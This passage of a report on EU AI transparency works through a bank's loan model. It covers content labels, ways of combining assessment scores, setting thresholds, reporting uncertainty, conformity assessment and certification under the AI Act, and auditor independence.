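Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice for these marks and labels, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission issued an opinion on 8 July that the code is adequate, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed it the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the rules on generated content. It doesn't cover the chatbot notice, so providers have to choose and justify their own design for that.

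According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), signatories that publish deepfakes commit to placing labels where people will immediately notice and recognise them under normal conditions. Most viewers may overlook a label even if it follows placement rules exactly, so this commitment also needs to be tested with people.

The EU has designed three optional icons for such labels: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for content partly modified with AI. Using them doesn't prove compliance. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that in user tests, the basic icon did better on every measure when it came with a text label such as "modified". CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* adds that the Commission encourages plain wording that assistive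 technology can read, which is another reason to pair an icon with text.

A label can mislead people even when everyone sees it. In 2024, Altay and Gilardi published two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. This happened because people took the label to mean that AI had written the whole text without supervision. Research summarised by AlgoSoc also supports the criticism that generic labels often give people too little information and lead to misunderstandings about how the content was produced. AlgoSoc recommends labels that show how much AI was involved, which the two more specific EU icons partly do.

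Labels can also change what people believe about unlabelled content. In evidence to the drafters of the code, AlgoSoc warned that people may take a missing label as a sign that a human made the content, and called for user testing before deployment. That inference is unsafe because the law exempts much AI-generated text from visible labelling. Testers should therefore include unlabelled AI-generated items and ask participants who made each item and how much of it AI produced. If a new label helps people identify the labelled videos but makes them more confident that the unlabelled ones are real, the bank should report both effects.

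## Combining the results into a score or a verdict

The assessor now has a separate result for each criterion, but the bank has to make one decision. Suppose it wants to replace its loan model, and two companies offer competing systems, A and B. The assessor tests both and records the share of cases that pass:

| Criterion | Cases tested | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 20 entries in the technical file | 0.90 | 0.70 |
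| Traceability | 300 past decisions | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness | 100 refusal letters | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Comprehension | 60 readers | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Notices | 100 chatbot users | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five scores divided by five. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, which for system A is (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 1.00)^(1/5) ≈ 0.702. The assessor could also judge each system by its lowest score.

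| Rule | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.702 | 0.700 | Nearly a tie |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |

Most of the established guidance on choosing a rule for combining results comes from work on ranking countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers how to scale the results, how to weight them, and whether a good result may make up for a bad one.

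### Scaling

All five scores run from 0 to 1, but they aren't directly comparable. A score of 0.95 is mediocre for reproducing decisions when a system has complete logs, but it would be exceptional for the share of readers who understood a letter.

A common method, min-max scaling, gives the worst product 0 and the best product 1 on each criterion. With only two products, if A is better on three criteria and B on two, A would average 0.6 and B 0.4, however small the real differences were. Adding a third product could also change the scores of the first two.

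Fixed reference points avoid this. Suppose 20 per cent of readers find the error even when the letter gives no reasons. If the assessor scores that level as 0, A's comprehension score becomes (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.375 and B's becomes 0.625. A still has the higher arithmetic mean (0.725 against 0.685), but B now has the higher geometric mean (0.684 against 0.663).

### Weights

The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements and points out that equal weights are also a choice. The table uses the original scores. B's mean is 0.70 under any weights because its five scores are identical.

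| Weights | A's arithmetic mean | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria equal | 0.75 | A |
| Faithfulness and comprehension count double | 0.66 | B |
| The other three count double | 0.83 | A |
| Traceability, explainability and communication each count for a third | 0.79 | A |

Faithfulness and comprehension together have 40 per cent of the weight in the first row. At 50 per cent, A and B would tie.

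The last row weights the three parts of transparency in the Guidelines equally, which gives individual criteria unequal weight. Notices get a third of the total because they are the only criterion under communication, while faithfulness gets a sixth. Overlapping criteria can also distort the result. If documentation and traceability scores both mainly reflect how carefully a company keeps records, the mean counts record-keeping twice.

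One way to choose weights is to give each member of a panel 100 points to distribute among the criteria. The OECD considers this workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, but warns that people may reward what seems urgent rather than what is important. The weighting method can greatly affect the result. In the OECD handbook's example ranking of 23 countries by technological achievement, Korea came anywhere from second to sixth depending on how the weights were set.

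AI rankings are just as sensitive to the choice of weights. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares eight language models on eight characteristics. GPT-4 came first when robustness had most of the weight, and Llama 2 came first when the weights were equal or favoured low toxicity. To address this, Steinle draws many random sets of weights and counts how often each model wins. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, A beats B in about 69 per cent of them. That figure alone doesn't justify buying A, because it includes weightings that almost ignore faithfulness.

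Whatever the bank chooses, it should write down the weights and its reasons before testing. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) asks for such choices to be declared and justified in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare providers.

### Whether strength may offset weakness

With an arithmetic mean, a company adds 0.02 to its overall score whether it raises documentation from 0.90 to 1.00 or faithfulness from 0.40 to 0.50. Improving the documentation might take a week of writing, so the company will probably do that.

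The geometric mean gives a better incentive, because improving A's documentation would add about 0.015, while improving its faithfulness would add 0.032. It also penalises uneven results. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. High scores can still offset low ones under a geometric mean, though less easily, which is why A still ties with B.

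In the loan case, A's strengths and weaknesses affect different people. Auditors and technical staff use the documentation, while applicants get the letters, and 60 per cent of A's letters give the wrong reasons. Suppose 100 refused applicants have a serious error in their files. To contest it, they need a letter that names the right fact and that they understand. If the two scores are independent, about 20 of the 100 could do so with system A (0.40 × 0.50) and about 49 with system B (0.70 × 0.70), however good the documentation is.

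*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about a different set of qualities, including whether a system communicates its uncertainty. It holds that a system should meet a separate threshold for each quality, because one with a good average can still fail in a way that makes it unsafe for a particular group to rely on.

Judging a system by its lowest score prevents high scores from offsetting low ones, but it ignores every other score. A system that scored 0.40 on everything would tie with A, whose lowest score is 0.40.

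Some designers keep the average and add a cap. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents from 0 to 100 with a weighted sum of ten scores. The total can't exceed 30 if an agent scores 29.9 or less on security, execution integrity or tool faithfulness (whether its answer matches what its tools returned). The cap stops nine good scores from hiding a very bad one, but it also means that a small change in one score can greatly change the total. An agent with full marks elsewhere would jump from 30 to 94 if its tool faithfulness rose from 29 to 31. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (2025) uses gentler caps. One unmet requirement limits a mechanism's score to 40 per cent and the wider category's score to 80 per cent, so a buyer who sees only the category score might not suspect a problem.

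### How existing tools report results

The ALTAI web tool gives no overall score. The organisation rates itself on each of the seven requirements from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023). The tool plots the results on a radar chart with one axis per requirement. Readers tend to judge such a chart by its area, which is misleading because doubling every rating quadruples the area.

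The chart plots transparency on a single axis, so it can't show that a system has excellent records but false explanations. Rajamäki and colleagues used the tool on three pilot projects in care for older people, and transparency came out best overall. Yet two of the three projects received a recommendation to consider surveying users on whether they understood the system's decisions, and one received a recommendation to start explaining its decisions to users.

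The tool generates this advice from other questions, so it may not match the chart. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, the two lowest-rated requirements produced no recommendations. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence: A review and recommendations*, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) add that users can't see how much each question contributes to the result. They also criticise the tool for ignoring risk, since software that assigns aeroplane seats needs much less governance than software that flies the plane.

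Tokas and colleagues found that the tool has no "don't know" option, so their assessors had to guess. Their transparency ratings differed widely: the company that used the product gave the highest, and an outside analyst gave the lowest. Neither chart shows which ratings were guesses.

Other researchers publish a single number. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, combine accuracy, explainability and robustness into a compliance score. They calculated it for a simple model trained on German loan records:

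| Way of combining | Score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 | 0.603 to 0.661 |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 | 0.492 to 0.567 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the model would clearly pass under one rule and clearly fail under the other. The explainability component also measures only how much the model's predictions change when someone removes inputs, which is narrower than its name suggests. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists this family of measures without endorsing it, describes explainability "in terms of human understanding and oversight", but the component involves no explanations or readers. A bank could therefore get a high score and still send false letters.

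### The case for and against a single score

People who have to choose between products need some way of ranking them. Steinle tested a method without weights that discards a product only if another product beats or equals it on everything. In tests on two sets of language models, this method never removed more than about half of the candidates. It wouldn't remove A or B. Radclyffe and colleagues want companies to be able to compare themselves with their peers, as they can with credit ratings and car safety ratings. Public rankings can also put pressure on companies, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index led some of them to disclose more.

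The OECD warns that a composite score can disguise serious failings and invite simplistic conclusions. It can also look far more precise than it is. Nag and colleagues report average trust scores of 95.1 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.6 for GPT-5, but they haven't yet calibrated the weights against evidence, and one of the five language models they tested also judged all the results.

A single score is easiest to defend when all its components matter to the same person and that person can look them up. A loan system affects people with different needs, and most applicants will never see the components. The bank should therefore not use a single score to decide whether a system is acceptable, but it can use one to rank acceptable systems.

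### A profile with minimum levels

The alternative is to report each result separately, next to the lowest acceptable level. The European Commission's *COIN 2023 Opening* (2023) calls a collection of related indicators a scoreboard, as distinct from a composite indicator. The bank's might look like this:

| Criterion | Who depends on it most | Minimum | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
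| Documentation | Technical staff, auditors | 0.90 | 0.90, pass | 0.70, fail |
| Traceability | Complaints investigators | 0.99 | 0.95, fail | 0.70, fail |
| Faithfulness | Refused applicants | 0.95 | 0.40, fail | 0.70, fail |
| Comprehension | Refused applicants | 0.80 | 0.50, fail | 0.70, fail |
| Notices | Chatbot users | 0.90 | 1.00, pass | 0.70, fail |

Neither system is good enough for loan decisions. All three rules at the start of this comparison would have produced a winner or a tie, and none would have shown that the bank should buy neither. Each company can also use the profile to see what to fix.

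The minimums depend on the use. If the bank were only choosing which customers receive a leaflet about savings accounts, it might accept a minimum of 0.60 on every measure. B would then pass, and A would fail on faithfulness and comprehension.

Minimum levels give a company little reason to improve once it has passed, and a tiny difference near the minimum can decide the result. Ranking the systems that pass by their geometric mean helps with the first problem, and reporting uncertainty with the second.

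### Where thresholds can come from

The bank can start with the law, which it has to follow. Some legal limits are numbers, such as the six months for which the AI Act requires companies to keep logs, but most are expressed in words. For example, the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" but sets no acceptable rate of wrong letters. The bank owes this explanation to every applicant who asks for it, so meeting a threshold of 95 faithful letters in 100 when testing the system doesn't make the other five lawful.

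A risk analysis can produce a number. Suppose 2 per cent of the bank's 5,000 refusals a year, or 100, involve a serious error in the file. If 95 per cent of letters are faithful and 80 per cent of readers understand them, about 76 of these applicants could identify the error and 24 could not. The bank can then ask whether 24 is acceptable and what it would cost to halve it. But the 2 per cent is an estimate, and the bank cannot settle what is acceptable by calculation. Tokas and colleagues note that this is partly a question of values. Sokolov and colleagues let the threshold depend on how much risk the operator will accept, but in the loan case the operator is the bank, and the applicants bear most of the harm.

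A threshold can be based on the scores of comparable systems, which show what is achievable. It can also be based on human performance. Rajamäki and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' acceptance of AI depended on how far it outperformed the average specialist. Similarly, the bank could test how often its loan officers give the true reasons for decisions they made without a model. But comparing a system with weak ones sets a low standard. For example, half of the radiology products that Fehr and colleagues assessed would have passed a threshold set at their median score, despite their poor public documentation.

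Finally, the bank can ask the people concerned to help set the threshold, including debt advisers, loan officers and recently refused applicants. They may know of harms that the risk analysis missed, and a threshold they helped to set is easier to defend. But the result depends on who is invited and who can attend. Unlike applicants, companies can send paid staff to every meeting, so the group may agree on a threshold that the companies already meet.

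The bank should treat legal duties as fixed, use the risk analysis to propose the remaining numbers, and have applicants' representatives challenge them. Comparable systems are best used to check whether a number is attainable. If no system reaches it, the bank can still choose not to automate the decision.

### Reporting uncertainty

The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* recommends publishing scores with confidence intervals. With the sample sizes in the first table, and assuming independent errors, A's lead of 0.05 on the arithmetic mean has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.02 to 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance. The mean obscures the clearest difference between the two systems, which is B's lead of 0.30 on faithfulness, with an interval from about 0.17 to 0.43.

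Errors in the components of a score are often not independent. If the assessor uses the same letters to test faithfulness and comprehension, an unusual batch can affect both results. Sokolov and colleagues recommend a paired bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly resamples the original cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates all the components each time. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so between 94.1 and 97.1 per cent of the time with this method. The range was 80.2 to 99.8 per cent when they ignored the connection between components.

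Intervals also allow three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. This is stricter than the bank's original faithfulness criterion, which required at least 95 faithful letters in a sample of 100. A system with 96 would meet that criterion, but its interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.98, so the true share may be below 0.95. Since a computer runs the deletion test, the assessor can check 500 letters instead. If 485 were faithful, the interval would be about 0.951 to 0.982, and the system would pass.

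The more minimums a system has to meet, the more likely it is to fail one by chance. A system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77 per cent chance of passing them all. The assessor should therefore allow a larger second sample when a result is undecided, but set its size in advance and count the first sample too. Otherwise a company could keep asking for new tests until it passed by luck.

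## Certifying that a system is transparent

Most people can't check a bank's refusal letters against its model. The Guidelines therefore suggest that certain organisations could certify to the public that an AI system is transparent, accountable and fair, using standards suited to the field and the type of AI. But they say certification can "never replace responsibility" and that people still need ways to have decisions reviewed and corrected. If a certified model refuses someone because of another person's debts, the bank still has to correct the mistake.

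### Who judges and who signs

Companies use words such as "assessed", "audited" and "certified" loosely, so a buyer should ask who examined the system and who signed the result.

| Procedure | Who examines the loan model | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, such as ALTAI | The software company or the bank | Nobody has to |
| Audit | An internal or outside auditor, against criteria agreed with the client | The auditor signs a report |
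| Certification | A body independent of the company, against the scheme's criteria | The body signs a certificate |
| Conformity assessment by internal control | The provider, against the AI Act | The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity |
| Conformity assessment with a notified body | An outside body that a member state has designated for the task | The notified body signs a certificate, and the provider still signs the declaration |

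The CE marking appears on a system after either kind of conformity assessment. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. A marking without a number means that the company assessed the system itself.

### The loan model under the AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act determines which procedure applies:

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
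| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems without such standards | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The software company can therefore assess the loan model itself. Annex VI of the Act requires it to check that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the model meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and that the company designed and monitors the model as documented. It then signs the declaration, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the declaration for ten years. If the transitional rule for older systems covers version 3.2, the company may not have to do any of this.

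No outsider has to look at the model before the bank starts using it. The company knows its own model best, and outside assessment of every high-risk system would need many more qualified assessors. But the company profits from a favourable result. Authorities can examine the system later and impose fines. This may deter careless declarations, but it comes too late for people the bank has already refused. The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies for credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8.

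The declaration also covers only the requirements for the system itself, not the bank's duty to explain individual decisions under Article 86 or the GDPR. The company could truthfully declare that its model complies while the bank sends letters that give the wrong reasons. A bank that wants assurance about its letters has to arrange a separate test.

### What a harmonised standard changes

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For biometric systems, standards can also remove the need for a notified body. For the loan model, they don't change who carries out the assessment, but they give the company more definite criteria to check than the phrase "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13.

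The presumption begins only when the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, what it checks before citing a standard. The standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A transparency standard that met all these conditions would be a large improvement on ALTAI.

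The standards are late. The European Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. To save time, CEN and CENELEC later asked their AI committee to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

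| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development; public enquiry in Germany until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | In development |

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first citation on 19 October 2026. Portail Qualité already listed EN 18286 as published in July, so about three months or more passed between publication and citation. A similar delay for the standards due in 2027 would leave companies little time to use them before the high-risk duties apply.

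EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality, such as who approves changes and how it handles complaints. It supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not with Article 13. The software company could follow it perfectly and still have no evidence that anyone can interpret the model's scores.

Buyers may also see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard for managing AI. The Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because it uses "risk" in a different sense and its management system has a different objective. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show that a company is well organised, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

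If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### The draft standard on transparency

The part number of the transparency standard has changed. An earlier list from Portail Qualité put logging, transparency and human oversight in prEN 18229-1, and accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2. The committee has since split the first part into three, and prEN 18229-2 is now the transparency standard. Older articles that cite prEN 18229-2 may therefore be about accuracy.

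According to its published scope, CEN's draft provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector. It is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, such as the software company.

The standard probably won't settle what a refused applicant should receive. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which includes Article 13, on information for deployers, but not Article 86. Because the standard has to suit every sector, it is unlikely to set a number such as 95 faithful letters in 100. It might require companies to set and justify their own number, which would be more than the Guidelines ask for.

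Until it appears, companies can use ISO/IEC 12792, a published international standard. DIN's *Information technology* describes the draft as a taxonomy of information elements that helps different groups identify what they need to know about an AI system. The software company could use it to find omissions in its documentation, but not to establish whether the documentation is true. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, covers objectives and approaches for explainability. Following either document gives no presumption of conformity.

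### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and outsiders have trouble finding out who takes part in their work. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the minutes and working documents. The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

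The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision, which found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions, which it doesn't have to follow.

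The Commission had argued that drafts are not yet law and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. It couldn't supply the experts' affiliations because it doesn't have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. In a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group in 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

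That is some reassurance, but a headcount doesn't show who wrote which sentence. The secrecy matters more because the work isn't purely technical. The European Ombudsman noted at the start of the inquiry that the drafters also have to make discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights. Deciding how many applicants may receive a wrong explanation is one such choice. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the CJEU has ruled on public access to finished harmonised standards but not to minutes or lists of participants.

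These rules may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the current one on European standardisation.

### A voluntary certificate: IEEE CertifAIEd

Companies can already apply for IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme run by the engineering association that published IEEE 7001. Its four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE says the transparency criteria concern the values embedded in a system's design and openness about the choices made in developing and operating it.

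The criteria start from a map of factors that promote transparency (drivers) and factors that hinder it (inhibitors). In the loan case, a policy of publishing test results would be a driver, and a supplier's refusal to discuss its data would be an inhibitor. IEEE derives requirements from these factors, assigns them to the developer, operator or other responsible party, and describes acceptable evidence.

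The loan model would go through roughly these steps. An assessor trained by IEEE first draws up a profile of the system, covering its purpose, the people it affects and the harm it could do. The profile determines which criteria apply and how demanding they are. The company then supplies evidence for each requirement, and the assessor compiles a written case for certification. A separate certifier reviews the case before IEEE awards its mark.

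This has two advantages over ALTAI. Someone outside the company judges the evidence, and a second person checks that judgement. Assigning requirements to particular parties also prevents the company and the bank from each assuming that the other will test the letters.

The main weakness is the focus on being open about choices. The company could disclose how it chose its explanation software, who approved it and what its limits are, and the software could still produce letters that give the wrong reasons. An assessor might ask for a deletion test as evidence, but a buyer can't infer from the mark that anyone ran one. The mark also creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

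### Explanations in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the Guidelines as a starting point for its 2020 AI roadmap, then worked out what they would mean for certifying aircraft and air traffic systems. Under its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), applicants must answer a version of ALTAI adapted to aviation and provide evidence that they meet numbered objectives for explainability.

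The levels in the title refer to the AI's role. At level 1 it assists a person, and at level 2 it works with a person as part of a team. The objectives that apply depend on the level and on how serious a failure would be.

EASA separates the explanations that a pilot or controller needs during operation from those that engineers, authorities and accident investigators need before or after it. The table paraphrases some of the objectives and applies them to the bank.

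| EASA objective | Equivalent for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Identify who needs explanations and what for | A list of audiences with the purpose of each explanation |
| Indicate how confident the system is in its output | A range around the score of 14.2 per cent |
| Detect inputs outside the approved conditions and alert the user | A warning that an applicant's income is far above any in the training data |
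| Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | A log that allows the assessor to replay a refusal |
| Let users judge from the explanation whether the output is appropriate | Reasons that help an officer notice another person's debts |
| Suit the timing and level of detail to the task | Three reasons on the officer's screen, with more on request |
| Ensure that the explanation is valid | A deletion test |

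The last objective covers faithfulness, which ALTAI omits. The warning about unusual inputs is also useful, because an explanation can accurately describe a score that has no basis.

The concept paper doesn't set a pass mark for explanations either. The applicant proposes how to show it has met each objective, and EASA decides whether the evidence is good enough. This can work because EASA can refuse approval and employs engineers who can challenge the applicant, whereas nobody can refuse approval for a credit-scoring model before it goes on sale.

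| | IEEE CertifAIEd | EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AI in any sector | Machine learning in aviation |
| Main subject | Openness about design and operation | Explanations, warnings and recordings that the system itself must provide |
| Who judges | An assessor, then a separate certifier | A public authority |
| If the system fails | The company doesn't get the mark | The authority can withhold approval |
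| Main audience | Depends on the system's profile | Pilots, controllers, engineers and investigators |

EASA's approach doesn't provide explanations to passengers, who don't need them to contest a decision. This omission is important for the bank, because refused applicants can't properly contest a refusal without an explanation. EASA is still turning its objectives into formal rules, and in November 2025 it published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.

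The bank could combine the two approaches for the loan model. It could use EASA's objectives to decide what the system must do, test the refusal letter with applicants, and have an assessor and a separate certifier judge the results.

### Certificates for procedures

A company's procedures are easier to certify than its results. An auditor can read a procedure in an afternoon and apply the same checklist to a bank, a hospital and a car maker. But a company with good procedures on paper can still sell a bad product.

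The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In *Schmitt* (2017), the CJEU held that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits.

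For the loan model, the equivalent of opening an implant is to draw letters from the archive without warning and test them against the stored model. It is still useful to certify procedures as well, because a sample shows only what the letters were like on the day of the test, and good procedures make it more likely that they stay that way.

### Certificates without thresholds

"Certified as transparent" has a definite meaning only if the certificate states what the system had to achieve. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) agrees with the Fraunhofer catalogue that minimum requirements depend on the context. It therefore proposes general minimum requirements, and the risk determines how rigorously a company must fulfil them.

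Risk-based criteria help a company plan its work, but they leave two certifiers free to set different minimums for the same loan model. A certificate can solve this without a universal threshold if it prints the minimums next to the results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, with fingerprints of the model, the conversion software and the letter software |
| Use | Personal loans of up to €20,000 at this bank, with a cutoff of 10 per cent |
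| Traceability | Reproduced 300 of 300 refusals; minimum 99 per cent |
| Faithfulness | 485 of 500 letters passed the deletion test (95 per cent interval 95.1 to 98.2 per cent); minimum 95 per cent |
| Comprehension | 172 of 200 recent credit applicants found the error (80.5 to 90.1 per cent); minimum 80 per cent |
| Not tested | The chatbot, and letters in languages other than German |
| Validity | One year, or until a change that isn't on the attached list |
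| Payment | The software company paid the certifier |

A debt adviser who thinks 80 per cent is too low for comprehension can see the figure and object to it. The list of what nobody tested matters as much as the results, because people tend to assume that a certificate covers everything the company sells. A scheme could also set minimums one sector at a time, since lenders' refusal letters are much more like one another than like a radiology report.

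### Changes after certification

A certificate describes the version the certifier tested. Suppose a certifier approves version 3.2 in January and the company replaces it with version 3.3 on 1 September. If the bank sends 5,000 refusals evenly over the year, about 1,670 come from a version nobody certified. This is easy to detect if somebody compares the fingerprints in the bank's log with the certificate.

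The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. If the bank made a substantial modification, for example by retraining the model on its own loans in a way nobody had planned for, it would become the provider and have to do the new assessment.

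Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for systems in Annex III. A model updated quarterly could change about 16 times in that period. Each change may look too small to trigger a new assessment, but minor changes can add up. The rule also depends on the provider recognising that a change affects compliance, which it may not know until it reruns the tests.

Aviation has stricter rules for changes. Companies classify each change to an approved design as minor or major, and major changes generally need the authority's approval. EASA's concept paper also excludes systems that keep learning in operation, so the model in the aircraft is the one the applicant tested.

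For loans, the bank and the certifier could agree on a list of permitted changes, such as retraining on newer records with the same thirty inputs. Each new version would have to pass the automated tests before release. The replay and deletion tests need little more than computing time, so the company can repeat them every quarter. The test with readers is expensive, but it needs repeating only when the letter's wording or layout changes, or when different people start to receive it. The certificate would end if the system used a new input, switched to a different kind of model or was applied to mortgages.

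The certifier should also test new letters once a year, even if the software has not changed. If the credit bureau starts to report debts differently, or the bank attracts a new group of customers, the same model may produce letters that no longer pass.

### What auditors get to see

A certifier can only test what the company makes available. If the company offers only an online service limited to 1,000 queries a day, the 406,000 model runs in the deletion test would take more than a year. The service might also run a different version from the one that scores applicants, and a certifier without the model file couldn't tell.

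Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems. They recommend giving auditors access to the model's inner workings and to information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. For the loan model, unlimited queries are enough for the deletion test, but the certifier needs the training data to check whether the company tested the model on its training records.

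The AI Act gives notified bodies full access to the training, validation and test data where they need it. They can also get access to the model and its parameters if they give reasons and have exhausted other reasonable means of checking. But no notified body examines a credit-scoring model, so the certifier's access depends on its contract. The bank should negotiate that access before buying the model, while the seller still wants the sale.

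Companies often refuse access to protect trade secrets. Under the Guidelines, auditability doesn't require companies to publish their business models or intellectual property. A certifier can sign a confidentiality agreement and run the tests on a computer at the company's offices, taking away only the results. The sample certificate above reveals nothing about the 400 trees that would let a competitor copy them.

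The company may go further and claim that the results themselves are secret. An assessor should not accept this, because a certificate with secret results gives the public nothing to rely on except the certifier's name. If a fact really is sensitive, the certifier can state in the certificate which fact it saw but left out. The certifier should refuse to certify any criterion if it couldn't see the evidence for it.

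### Who pays the certifier

A certifier whose clients choose and pay it has a reason to be lenient, since a company that fails can go elsewhere next time. Even if every certifier is honest, a company can improve its chance of an undeserved pass by applying to several. Suppose each certifier has a 10 per cent chance of passing a system that should fail. A company that applies to five has a 41 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵), if their errors are independent. A public register of applications, including failed and withdrawn ones, would show how many certifiers a company had tried.

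The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and bars them from consulting work that would compromise their judgement. Private schemes need the same rule, because an auditor who advised the company on its letters would later be assessing their own advice. Separating the assessor from the certifier, as IEEE does, helps only if the company can't choose both.

Good experimental evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central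 pool and had others repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Explanations are harder to measure than chimney smoke, but the deletion test is repeatable enough to use the same arrangement. Banks that buy the same loan model could pay the certifier from a common fund, choose it by lot, and have a second certifier retest 50 of the 500 letters. The first certifier would then gain little from passing a bad letter and would have a fair chance of being caught.
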